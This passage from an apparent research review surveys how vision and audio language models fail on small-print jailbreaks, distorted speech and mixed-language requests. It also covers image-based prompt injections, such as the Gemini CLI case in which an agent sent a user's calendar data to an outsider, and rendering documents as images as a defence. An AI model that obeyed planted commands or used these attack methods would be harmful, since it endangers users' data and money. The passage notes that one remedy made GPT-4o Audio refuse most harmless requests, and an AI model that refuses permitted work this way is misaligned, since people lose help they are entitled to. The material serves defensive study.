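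Training would provide a more direct test. A developer could teach a model to refuse harmful requests in small print without changing its image encoder or reading ability. If coverage was the problem, refusals should recover on new small-print requests while probes still detect the harm late. If lateness was the problem, refusals should recover only as far as the training makes the harm register earlier. With an open model, a researcher could also add the missing harmfulness signal to the early layers while the model reads small print. If refusals returned, that would support Song and colleagues' account, especially if adding an equally strong signal to later layers had less effect.

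A third possibility, which neither paper tests properly, is that misread letters disguise the harmful words. Claude read 92% of characters correctly at 7.5 pixels, which would leave about 70 errors in a 900-character prompt. Its compliance disappeared at almost the same point as its reading errors. Misspellings can also get past refusals in typed text, as they did on Llama-2-13B in the SALAD-Bench tests. The 92% average does not show which letters were wrong. Much of each prompt was stock role-play wording that a model could guess from context, so Claude may have read the words naming the harm less accurately than the rest.

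The transcription remedy counts somewhat against this third explanation, since Qwen3-VL usually refused after judging its own imperfect transcript. But the reminder to look for harm could have made up for the errors. A cleaner test would be to give the model the faulty transcript as typed text, with no reminder. If it complied, the spelling errors would be enough to explain the result, and if it refused, the cause would have to be how it processes the picture. Misreading probably isn't the only cause, because Qwen3-VL-32B complied with 67% of the 18.8-pixel pictures while reading 99.4% of their characters correctly.

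### Why Claude complied more often than in the font-size study

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, attacks on the same Claude model succeeded less often in small print, with the success rate rising from 10.5% at 8 pixels to a plateau of about 18%. In Song and colleagues' study, the rate was 42.9% at 7.5 pixels, 36.1% at 11.3 pixels and almost zero from 18.8 pixels upwards. Song and colleagues therefore found more compliance than *Reading Between the Pixels* in small print and less in large print.

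Claude reads large letters easily, so the difference in large-print results mostly reflects how persuasive the prompts are. The Cisco team used ready-made jailbreaks that worked on Claude nearly half the time when typed, whereas Song and colleagues' role-play prompts never worked when typed. In Chen and colleagues' tests, where FigStep pictures contained requests without a role-play story, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with about 1%.

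However, a different starting success rate doesn't explain the small-print results. About 82% of the Cisco pictures failed against Claude even when fully legible, so the success rate had plenty of room to rise. If Claude had lost its refusals on those prompts as often as it did in the Song study at 11.3 pixels, roughly 36% of the failures would have become successes, bringing the total success rate at 10 to 12 pixels to about 48%. The measured rate was 18.8% to 21.6%, so whatever weakened Claude's refusals in the Song study was nearly absent in the Cisco study.

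The wording of the prompts may still be responsible. Song and colleagues used the same role-play framing for all 770 prompts, so the prompts are in a sense variations on one jailbreak. If that wording works on Claude in small print, the whole curve rises. The Cisco set mixed many human-written templates with machine-generated prompts, so a weakness specific to one wording would hardly show in the average. Without the role-play framing, small print added only six to nine points on Doubao and Qwen3-VL, which makes this explanation more plausible, but Song and colleagues did not run that comparison on Claude.

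Cropping is another obvious difference. The Cisco team always used a canvas 1,024 pixels square. By the earlier estimate of letter proportions, 900 characters of 8-pixel type would cover only about 3% of it. In the Song study, the same prompt in 7.5-pixel type would fill a picture of about 30,000 pixels, so at least one side would be shorter than 200 pixels. Anthropic has warned that images this small may degrade performance. But *Know When to Zoom* found that models need larger letters on larger canvases, so Claude may have found 8-pixel type harder to read in the Cisco pictures. That would help explain the low rate at 8 pixels, but not at 10 to 12 pixels, where success had already plateaued.

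White space might also affect refusal directly. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of one attack, with different padding and borders, on Gemma-3-4B. The version with more white space succeeded 60% of the time and the other 41%. That would predict more success on the Cisco canvas, though, and padding made little difference to Doubao and Qwen3-VL in Song and colleagues' own test. Cropping probably isn't the main reason, but nobody has tested it on Claude.

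Image resizing can be ruled out more confidently. The Cisco pictures fit within Claude's size limits, and the small-print pictures in the Song study are far smaller. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the only change to an image that fits is a narrow strip of padding at the right and bottom edges, so the letters reached Claude at the size the researchers drew them. The sharpest pictures may have been wide enough for the system to shrink, but their letters started at 37.5 pixels and would have remained easy to read.

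Differences between the judges may explain part of the gap. The Cisco judge was given the harmful purpose of each prompt and checked whether the answer would help with it. Song and colleagues' judges were apparently given only the answer, and they counted willingness to help with an obviously harmful request as unsafe. If Claude misread a prompt and gave a harmful answer to a somewhat different request, the Song judges could count a success where the Cisco judge would not. Such cases would be most common in small print, but they would have to be very common to explain a gap of 25 or 30 points.

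The single role-play framing is most likely the main cause, though cropping and judging may also contribute. A simple test would be to put the 770 role-play prompts on the Cisco canvas, crop the Cisco prompts to their text, and score every answer with both judges. Until someone does this, the 42.9% is best treated as evidence that Claude's refusals *can* fail on small text it can mostly read, at a rate that may be specific to one jailbreak.

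## Noisy, accented and altered speech

Accidental safety also occurs in models that take audio, because a model can mishear a spoken request just as it can misread a printed one. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models and counted separately the answers that were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. These made up 9.9% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2, the safest of the eight. Few other audio studies measure both what a model understood and whether it then complied, so it is often unclear whether a model was safe because it refused or because it misunderstood.

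### How speech reaches the model

A recording is a long series of air-pressure measurements, thousands per second. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) classifies models by how they represent this series. Some systems run a speech recognizer first and give the language model only the transcript. Others use an encoder to turn short stretches of sound into vectors, much as an image encoder does with patches of an image. Still others match each stretch to a unit from a fixed set of sounds, and the language model then processes these units like words.

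In a system that transcribes speech first, the model receives only text, so an unusual voice can weaken refusals only by causing transcription errors. A model that receives audio directly might understand every word of a harmful request and still comply, because its refusal training didn't include similar-sounding speech.

Loud noise can make a request unintelligible. For *Audio Jailbreak* (2025), a benchmark of spoken attacks, listeners rated the clarity of recordings from 0 to 10 as noise was added. After 13 rounds, most recordings scored below 4, meaning they were hard to understand. Echo and reverberation lay delayed copies of the speech over the original, which hides some sounds and leaves others clear. Speeding up a recording keeps every word but gives the model less audio for each. A word lasting 400 milliseconds fills ten of Gemma 4's 40-millisecond slices, but only five at double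 speed. An accent replaces some sounds with others that may be less common in the model's training data.

### Accents and misheard requests

The 9.9% figure for GPT-realtime-2 includes more than misheard speech. In about three-quarters of the *RedVox* test items, the harmful request was typed and the audio contained only silence or background noise. If the model responded to the noise and ignored the text, that also counted as safe by accident. In the spoken items, speakers typed part of the request to reduce misunderstandings, so a purely spoken test might find more of them.

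The results for accents are clearer evidence of mishearing. Savoldi and colleagues recorded real people, including non-native English speakers, and found that a non-native accent had a negligible or statistically insignificant effect on five of the eight models. The effect was strongest on GPT-realtime-2, which gave non-native speakers more answers that were harmless but unrelated to the request. The model would presumably mishear these speakers' ordinary questions too, and answer them less well.

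Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, found a larger effect with computer-generated voices. They played harmful English requests to five open models. The requests succeeded 2.5% of the time in voices trained on accented English, such as Kenyan or Australian, and 11.4% of the time in voices built for other languages, such as Japanese or Arabic. But a Japanese voice program reading English is a poor imitation of a Japanese person speaking it, and ordinary accents seem to matter less, judging by the recordings of real people.

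### Speed, echo and volume

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) tested the commercial models Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Audio. The team, from the AI security company Enkrypt AI, converted 190 harmful texts into synthetic speech and made five altered versions of each recording, for a total of 1,140 recordings. GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

The best-known result is that Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 63.3% of requests about child sexual exploitation when their speed was altered, while the other two models stayed below 25%. The set apparently contained only 30 requests, so 63.3% would be 19 of 30, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 78%, but the gap between the models is still too large to be chance. Most alterations of general harmful requests succeeded less than 10% of the time, but adding an echo to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and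 nuclear weapons succeeded 75.0% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74.0% on GPT-4o Audio.

Kumar and colleagues did not measure whether the models understood the audio. Their judge sorted answers into twelve types, including off-topic answers, but they published the breakdown only for an image model. So Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Audio may have either refused the speed-altered requests or failed to understand them. Refusal seems more likely, since both models evidently understood most of the weapons questions through an echo, although a change of speed distorts speech differently.

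Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 56.7% of the child-exploitation requests when the recordings were louder, though unaltered speech rarely got compliance outside the weapons category. Extra volume should do little to make clear speech easier to hear, so it may have weakened refusals in some other way.

Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025), edits to speed, tone and background noise raised attack success on GPT-4o Audio by less than 1.7 points. Machine noise raised success by 28.6 points on one other model and lowered it by 6.1 on another. *SPIRIT* (2025) reports that random noise left the safety of the open models it tested largely intact, but noise optimized against a model often got past its refusals.

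### Does success rise and then fall?

Roh and colleagues measured transcription errors and harmful answers on the same altered recordings. Their measure of legibility was the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

The rate can exceed 1, because a recognizer can add any number of words. These are the averages for the six voices trained on accented English:

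| Alteration | Word error rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.5% |
| Echo | 0.13 | 10.9% |
| Guitar reverberation | 0.33 | 35.4% |
| Room reverberation | 0.73 | 32.5% |
| Railway reverberation | 0.74 | 28.2% |

Success rises steeply and then declines slightly, which faintly resembles the inverted U found with images. Roh and colleagues instead conclude that success rises along with transcription errors. Not every model shows the decline. Qwen2-Audio, MiniCPM and Ultravox complied less under the two heavier reverberations than under the guitar one, but DiVA and MERaLiON complied more.

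Comparing the voices within a single alteration gives a slightly better test. Under railway reverberation, success fell from 31.4% for the Philippine voice (word error rate 0.48) to 24.8% for the Kenyan voice (1.05). Under the milder guitar reverberation, the Kenyan voice again had the most errors (0.62) but had the highest success rate, 40.9%. An inverted U would produce this reversal, but each accent had only one voice, and the voices may differ in other ways.

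The error rates also come from Whisper, a speech recognizer, rather than the models under attack. All five models are built on some version of Whisper, so the rates are a reasonable proxy. Even so, the models gave harmful answers to about a third of the recordings with room reverberation, where Whisper made about seven errors for every ten words. The models may have recognized more of the speech than Whisper did, or the gist may have been enough for them to answer.

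The study's tests in six languages can't settle the question, because the published table repeats some figures. Four models each have identical Spanish results for simulated whispering and railway reverberation, which looks like a copying error. A smaller test applied echo to German speech at three strengths. Success rose with each increase in echo on four models, but on MiniCPM it rose from 20.6% to 32.0% and then fell to 28.5%. Roh and colleagues did not report transcription accuracy at each strength.

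Aloufi and colleagues calculated a conditional attack success rate for speech, counting only requests that the model had understood. It was 9.9% for Phi-4-Multimodal and 11.4% for Qwen2-Audio, but all the recordings used one clean synthetic voice. When they deliberately distorted the speech, Qwen2-Audio's comprehension fell only slightly, but they did not report how often the model complied with the distorted requests. A full test would play the same requests at increasing levels of noise and record each model's transcripts, refusals and harmful answers.

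### Speech that models understand but do not refuse

Mixing languages is another way to make speech unfamiliar. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine models on 100 spoken harmful requests and 100 matching harmless ones, in five languages and in sentences that mixed two languages. When the speech mixed two languages other than English, the models answered 55.7% of the harmless requests, down from 70.9% in a single language, so they understood less. Yet the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 16.4% to 20.9%, or from about 16.7% to 23.1% when off-topic answers are left out.

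The judge was least reliable on these mixtures, agreeing with human reviewers 76.7% of the time. Most disagreements were over whether an answer was off-topic or harmful, and the adjusted figures depend on that distinction. The fall in refusals, from 81.5% to 69.8%, is more reliable.

The differences between models are larger than the effect of mixing languages. The transcription scores below come from a separate test on clean speech.

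| Model | Transcription score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 95.3 | 29.2% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 94.0 | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 87.3 | 11.1% |
| Voxtral | 63.2 | 48.3% |
| SALMONN | 3.8 | 17.7% |

The two Gemma models transcribed speech about equally well, but Gemma 4 complied with more than three times as many harmful requests. SALMONN could transcribe almost nothing, yet it picked a recording's topic from seven options 54% of the time and sometimes complied with harmful requests. Like LLaVA-1.5 with pictures, it could act on content that it could not transcribe.

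SALMONN also appeared safer with mixed languages, as its refusal rate rose from 72.0% to 84.3%, but some of the responses counted as refusals may be accidental safety. Ceccatelli and colleagues counted empty answers as refusals, whereas Cisco counted Claude's empty answers as failures to read. SALMONN also declined 61.8% of the harmless requests in a single language.

A remedy similar to the one for small print worked less well for speech. Ceccatelli and colleagues told the models to restate unclear speech as a coherent English request and check its intent before answering. Voxtral's harmful answers fell from 48.3% to 21.8%. GPT-4o Audio's fell only from 11.1% to 9.7%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from about 11% to 89%. Many of these harmless requests resembled the harmful ones, unlike those in the small-print test.

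*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models refused explicitly harmful requests about as often in clear speech as in text. They did worse when the speaker's voice was what made a request risky, as when a child asked how to replace a ceiling light. When asked, leading models could usually tell that the speaker was a child, and they responded suitably when told this in text, but they often ignored the same cue in the audio.

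Savoldi and colleagues found more harmful or borderline answers to speech than to text, but their requests included stereotypes, which models handle less consistently. Adding silent or noisy audio to a typed request raised the share of such answers by up to 20 percentage points on Voxtral, even though a typed request can't be misheard. Adding a blank image had a similar effect on Pixtral, another Mistral model.

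### Many altered versions of one request

Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024, sends a model many randomly altered versions of a request and succeeds if any of them works. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) compared attacks on ten open models. Plain harmful speech succeeded 7.1% of the time, compared with 22.3% and 45.8% for two kinds of Best-of-N attack.

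As with pictures, repeated tries soon defeat accidental safety. If a model has a chance *p* of understanding each version, and the tries are independent, its chance of understanding at least one of *n* versions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model understands 10% of the altered versions of a request, and each try is independent, it would understand at least one of 20 versions 88% of the time. Random alterations make the tries more independent than resending the same file would. But requests differ in difficulty. If half the requests were never understandable and the other half had a 20% chance per try, the average chance would still be 10%, but the model would understand only about 49% of the requests within 20 tries.

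Suppose one model understands 10% of versions and complies with 60% of the requests it understands, while another understands everything and complies with 6%. A single recording succeeds 6% of the time against either. If each model always responds the same way to a given request once it understands it, trying 20 versions raises the success rate against the first model to about 53%, while the rate against the second stays at 6%. Real refusals are less consistent, as Larsen found with typed requests, so repetition would probably raise the success rate against the second model too.

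## Turning documents into images to weaken hidden commands

An assistant that reads hotel reviews for a user may come across a review with a planted command, such as one to email the user's passport number to a stranger. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes weakening such prompt injections by having the application turn the review into an image before the model reads it. The model can still read the review but is less likely to obey a command in it. The user's request and the developer's instructions stay as typed text.

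The defence, called Pictionary, turns everything an application's tools fetch into images, because the application usually can't identify which material an attacker has written or changed. It removes none of the text and needs no change to the model.

### Why a picture carries less authority

Zhang and colleagues gave six models pairs of conflicting instructions, one typed and the other in a picture. For example, one instruction might be to write about a cat and the other to write about a dog. When the models received only one instruction, they followed it nearly every time, whether it was typed or in a picture. When they received both, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the typed one about twice as often as the pictured one, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often.

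Their explanation is that models learn to follow instructions mainly from typed examples, while pictures appear in training mostly as things to describe or answer questions about. Typographic jailbreaks have a similar explanation, which is that refusal training on typed text doesn't fully cover pictures. Putting text in a picture can therefore make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request, but also less likely to follow an instruction. A user attempting a jailbreak can make up for the second effect by typing an instruction to answer the request in the picture, as in FigStep. Someone who plants a command in a hotel review can't do this because they don't control the user's message.

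Comparisons of open models before and after instruction training partly support this. Qwen3.5-9B followed 2.4% of planted commands given as text before training and 69.0% after, while its rate for commands shown in images rose only from 0% to 4.8%. But InternVL3.5-38B already followed 50.0% of text commands and 2.4% of image commands before training, so instruction training can't be the whole cause of the gap.

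Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by training three open models on 12,379 harmless instructions shown as pictures. Afterwards, commands planted in pictures succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. The image encoder stayed fixed during training, so better vision is unlikely to explain the increase. However, they did not train matching models on the same instructions as typed text, so some of the increase could come from the models following instructions more readily in general.

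Converting documents to speech also weakened hidden commands. Attacks on GPT-Audio Mini succeeded 1.3% of the time with speech, compared with 27.3% with typed text. On Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the rate was 15.8% for speech and 50.5% for text.

### What the defence blocks and what it costs

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on two benchmarks. In DirectInject, a user asks the model to summarize a document and answer three questions about it, and the document contains a command to use an unrelated tool, for example to transfer money. In AgentDojo, an agent carries out longer tasks in banking, travel, office and messaging software, and the command appears in a tool's output. The table gives results for seven of the models. An attack on a task counted as successful if any of seven prewritten versions worked.

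| Attack success, typed → picture (%) | DirectInject | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 → 0.0 | 29.2 → 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 → 7.1 | 50.8 → 12.3 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4 → 58.9 | 60.8 → 22.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 → 64.3 | 32.3 → 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 → 55.4 | 83.1 → 41.5 |

Using pictures never made an attack more successful, but Qwen, Grok and Gemini still followed many of the commands. These attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adjust to a defence. Zhang and colleagues therefore had two automated systems search for stronger attacks, and paid seven experts to spend 144 hours on the same problem. The team then took every attack that had worked and tested it on six models in AgentDojo's banking tasks, both as typed text and as pictures.

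Replacing typed text with images helped Claude Haiku 4.5 most, cutting the attack success rate from 97.6% of tasks to 9.5%. On GPT-5.4 mini, the rate was 83.3% with typed text and 31.0% with images, and on Kimi-K2.6 it was 77.8% and 40.0%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite hardly improved, with 100% for typed text and 97.8% for images. The prewritten attacks had succeeded on only 49.2% of AgentDojo tasks when shown to Gemini as images, a result that greatly overstated the model's protection.

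The gain was also small for the two strongest models, whose rates fell from 14.3% to 11.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) and from 19.0% to 16.7% (GPT-5.5). The paper gives all percentages as out of 45 tasks, but these match 42, so each drop is a single task. The high starting rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 came from trials in which the researchers had told it to act without asking for clarification. In their trials with the default instructions, it carried out none of the attacks, often because it held back from vague financial requests.

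The defence has little effect on performance in tasks where the model needs only the meaning of a document. In simulated customer service, success fell by 0.9 to 2.1 points on the three models tested. Repairing software was harder, because an edit fails if the model gets one character of the existing code wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's success fell from 66% to 57% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 66% to 56%, while Kimi-K2.6's stayed at 65%. In these two tests, using images raised the cost of running the models by about 26% to 55%.

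### Which planted commands still work

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the same defence in more detail in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* They took 191 question-answering sources, each with a document and a question about it, and planted one of three kinds of command in the document. The append command was to add a marker after the answer, the format command was to put the marker and the answer on one line, and the replace command was to give a fixed phrase instead of the answer. The model had developer instructions not to trust the document.

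| Attack success, typed → picture (%) | Append | Format | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0 → 0.0 | 72.1 → 0.0 | 29.5 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 → 5.0 | 71.7 → 11.4 | 98.7 → 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0 → 47.3 | 97.9 → 59.8 | 30.6 → 0.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1 → 4.5 | 61.6 → 1.9 | 0.2 → 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9 → 0.6 | 89.3 → 6.7 | 3.6 → 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 5.1 → 0.0 | 0.9 → 0.0 |

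Converting documents to images completely stopped the append attack on GPT-5-nano, where it had worked on most documents. The conversion nearly stopped the append attack on Qwen3-VL-8B too, but the replace attack still succeeded 78% of the time. A test that used only append commands would have made Qwen look almost as well protected as GPT-5-nano. Gemini, by contrast, resisted replace commands but followed about half of the others. Claude Haiku 5.5 already ignored nearly all the commands when they were typed, so its success rates of zero are weak evidence that the defence works.

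All six models answered the original questions almost as well from images as from text, keeping at least 93% of their score. On questions that required combining two passages, however, Qwen's score fell from 59.2 with text to 36.7 with images. The defence can therefore make a small model much worse at the task it is meant to protect.

### How much of the protection comes from poor legibility

Liu and colleagues' attacks on Qwen succeeded more often when the letters in the page images were larger and so easier to read. Raising the font size from 20 to 32 increased the success rate of replace commands by more than 25 points, as did widening the page from 704 to 1,280 pixels. Part of Qwen's protection was therefore probably accidental safety that came from its difficulty reading the commands.

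An application could keep that part of the protection by rendering its documents poorly, but the model would misread the legitimate text too. Qwen scored 42.2 on ordinary questions at the coarsest setting, compared with 48.7 at the default.

*Render Before Reading* also hints that some of the protection may come from misreading. It counts an AgentDojo attack as successful only if the agent gets every detail right, and it separately counts all attempts, including failed ones. With typed text, GPT-5.4 mini tried to carry out the planted command in 42 of 130 tasks and succeeded in 38. With pictures, it tried in 16 and succeeded in 10, so a much larger share of its attempts failed. Misread account numbers could explain this, since the models often made errors on long strings of digits when transcribing the pages. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts also failed more often with pictures, even though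 it made no errors on numbers and addresses in the transcription test, so misreading is probably not the only reason.

Other results suggest that legibility matters less for some models. When Zhang and colleagues put very long documents into a single tall image, the text shrank and became hard to read, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite completed only 20% of its tasks. Splitting the text over several pages raised that to 70%, while attack success stayed at 1%. But typed attacks succeeded only 12% of the time in this test, so there was little room to see a difference.

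Wording and placement also matter. When Liu and colleagues reworded the commands and put them on a separate page, Qwen appended the exact text requested for 51% to 59% of the pictures, compared with 5% in the main test. They then measured what an attacker could gain from a few tries. For each model, they ranked 16 versions of each command on 30 documents and tried them in that order on 60 others.

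When the attacker could try up to eight versions of a command, the gap between typed and pictured append commands on Qwen shrank from 37 points to 3, and format commands succeeded 100% of the time in both forms. Trying more versions also largely closed the gap for both kinds of command on Gemini. On GPT-5-nano, pictures remained significantly safer however many versions the attacker tried. The low rates in the main table are therefore a reasonable guide to GPT-5-nano's protection but not to Qwen's, even though the two models' append results look similar.

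### Commands that models read but do not follow

If the defence worked mainly because models could not read the commands, they would be unable to say what the commands they did not obey were. Liu and colleagues asked three models to transcribe the commands from the images without carrying them out, and compared the results with how often the same models obeyed the commands while answering ordinary questions.

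| Commands in pictures (%) | Transcribed | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, append | 91.1 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, format | 97.8 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5-nano, append | 51.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-nano, format | 54.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, append | 66.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, format | 72.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, replace | 75.6 | 76.7 |

Qwen obeyed none of the append commands and 3.7% of the format commands that it transcribed correctly from pictures. These conditional attack success rates are far below the roughly 70% that Qwen reached with typed commands. GPT-5-nano transcribed only about half of its commands, so poor reading could in principle account for the other half of its failures. But a failed transcription doesn't prove that the model couldn't read the command. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen to transcribe 90 typed replace commands, it carried out 89 of them instead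 of transcribing them.

The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Liu and colleagues ran OCR on the page images and gave Qwen the resulting text, mistakes included, instead of the pictures. Across 89 sources, Qwen followed the append and format commands 71.0% of the time in the original text, 41.8% in the transcripts and 1.1% in the pictures. The OCR errors weakened the attack somewhat, but most of the protection disappeared when Qwen received the words as text. The test covered only Qwen, and only the two kinds of command that it rarely followed in pictures.

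The user's message also affects whether a model obeys. When the typed message permitted the model to follow the document's instructions, without repeating them, Gemini obeyed every pictured command, and Qwen obeyed far more than when the message forbade it, even though the pictures were identical. With permission, GPT-5-nano obeyed nearly all typed commands but far fewer pictured ones, so poor reading may still be part of the explanation for that model.

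Most of this protection therefore comes from the model reading the command but treating it as part of the document, which is neither accidental safety nor refusal. In the formula from the first section, rendering mainly lowers the chance that the model complies with what it has read.

The transcript result also shows that two defences can conflict. Song and colleagues made small-print jailbreaks less effective by having the model transcribe an image before answering. If an application does this with a document it has just turned into an image, any planted command becomes text again. The instruction to look for harm might catch a command to steal a password, but probably not one to recommend a particular hotel. Nobody has tested the two defences together. Developers who add a transcription step for other reasons, such as accuracy, could undo the image defence without noticing.

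### Where an image command is stored

Liu and colleagues also investigated where Qwen stores a planted command. A language model writes each word of its answer by drawing on the tokens before it, a process called attention. The researchers blocked attention to the tokens that covered the command, so that nothing else in the model could draw on them, and checked whether Qwen still produced the exact code the command asked for. The test used 48 sources.

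| Exact success, append / format (%) | Typed command | Pictured command |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 90.6 / 83.3 | 53.1 / 79.2 |
| Equally many other tokens blocked | 93.8 / 86.5 | 49.0 / 80.2 |
| Command's own tokens blocked | 0.0 / 0.0 | 46.9 / 76.0 |
| Whole page blocked | – | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Qwen stopped following a typed command once it lost access to the command's tokens. A command in an image still worked almost as well after Qwen lost access to the visual tokens covering it, and Qwen ignored it only after losing access to the whole page. The visual tokens for other parts of the page must therefore also have contained the command.

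A further test supports this. Liu and colleagues kept the command's own tokens blocked and replaced the rest of the page's visual tokens with those from a page that was identical except that its command named a different code. Qwen's answers switched to that code. When the replacement tokens came from a page without a command, Qwen stopped obeying. Information about the command could plausibly have reached the other tokens only through the image encoder, which mixes information between patches.

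This suggests that a filter would have to paint over a pictured command before the encoder processes the page, because discarding the visual tokens on top of the words isn't enough. The finding comes from one fairly small model and may not apply to designs such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which has no image encoder to spread the command. It indicates where Qwen keeps pictured commands but doesn't explain why Qwen obeys them less often.

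### Screen text that people can hardly see

Rendering untrusted material as an image can help only when the material arrives as text. An agent that works from screenshots already receives everything as an image, including commands that an attacker has made too faint for the user to notice.

In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* described such an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. When a user took a screenshot of a web page and asked about it, Comet's assistant read nearly invisible text in the image and used its browser tools to carry out the commands in it. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They demonstrated the attack but did not measure how often it works. They suspected that Comet extracted the text with OCR and passed it to the model along with the user's question. If so, extracting the text gave the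 command back the authority of typed text, much as Liu and colleagues' transcripts did.

Shrinking an image can make hidden text legible instead of destroying it. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show a command once a service shrinks them. In a case from August 2025, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, followed one of these commands and sent a user's calendar data to an outside email address. The user had no chance to stop it because the assistant's connection to other apps approved every action automatically. Trail of Bits advises developers to show users the picture that the model receives, and to require confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

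Current models read faint text reliably. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed barely visible words over a phone's screen and found that six models read them in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness. They did not test whether the models would obey the words.

Hidden text is common on ordinary web pages too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found prompts planted in text no more than one pixel high and, more often, in colours that barely stand out from the background. A defence that redraws a page's underlying text as an image makes these commands as legible as everything else. A screenshot of the page as the browser displays it would leave the one-pixel text unreadable, but the phone study shows that the model may still read the low-contrast text.

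Agents can also fall for commands in plain view. *VPI-Bench* (2025) recorded attack success rates of up to 51% against agents that operate a whole computer and up to 100% against those that operate a browser. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used pop-ups that looked like routine notices, such as a request to sign in again. Without a defence, agents built on Qwen3-VL-8B completed the attacker's goal about 90% of the time. With defences in place, they still did so about 92% of the time on average when the attacks were adapted to each defence.

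The agents could see the text of these pop-ups only in an image, but this protected them much less than turning documents into images does. This is probably because an agent has to act on what it sees on a screen. A sign-in notice looks like a step in the user's task, unlike a command in the middle of a hotel review.

### How long the defence is likely to last

Some of the protection comes from models reading text in images poorly, and it will shrink as they read better. The rest depends on what developers teach models to do with that text, and the training experiment in *Render Before Reading* shows that a fairly small amount of harmless data can weaken this part. Developers have strong reasons to train on such data, because they want agents to follow on-screen prompts and users to be able to photograph a page of instructions. Unless they also train models to distinguish the user's pictures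 from untrusted ones, the protection will probably weaken.

How familiar an image looks may also matter. Sun and colleagues found that models perform much more similarly on text and images when the images are real documents instead of computer-drawn text. Although this finding is about how well models answer, not whose instructions they follow, it suggests that some of the difference between text and images comes from unfamiliar-looking pictures, a problem that more training data would fix.

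Some models may soon gain little from the defence because they already ignore most commands planted in text. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average attack success rates of about 3% to 4% for the three GPT-5.6 models when commands arrive through outside content. These tests differ from those used to evaluate the defence, and a few percent is still a serious risk for an agent with access to a bank account. But turning documents into images prevented only one more banking attack on each of the two strongest models that Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested.

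The defence is most likely to be worthwhile for an application that uses a fixed version of a model, receives its documents as text and doesn't need every character to be exact. Even then, the developer would have to test that version with adaptive attacks and several kinds of command, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had almost no protection left under such a test. The developer would also need to repeat the test after every upgrade, because a new version could read the pictures equally well but follow more of the commands in them.

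## Which models still refuse when the content is legible

A model that reads a harmful request in a picture and refuses it should stay safe as its vision improves. Finding such models requires excluding the requests they misunderstood. Two large benchmarks from 2026 do this in different ways, and other tests give indirect evidence of what the models understood.

### Counting only the requests a model understood

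The conditional attack success rate has a counterpart for refusals:

conditional attack success rate = harmful answers to understood requests / understood requests

conditional refusal rate = refusals of understood requests / understood requests

A model's rates of harmful answers and refusals need not add up to 100%, because it can understand a harmful request and give a harmless answer, such as general safety advice. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same harmful content through several media at once. When that content came as sound and text with a picture or video, Gemini 3 Flash answered harmfully 28.8% of the time and refused 43.9% of the time, so it did neither in at least 27% of cases.

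*MMJailBench* provides a simple worked example. Its 16 models answered 130,560 requests written in pictures, and 40.59% of the attacks succeeded. The judge, GPT-5, marked 4.14% of the requests as misunderstood, which leaves 95.86%:

40.59% / (1 − 0.0414) = 40.59% / 0.9586 = 42.34%

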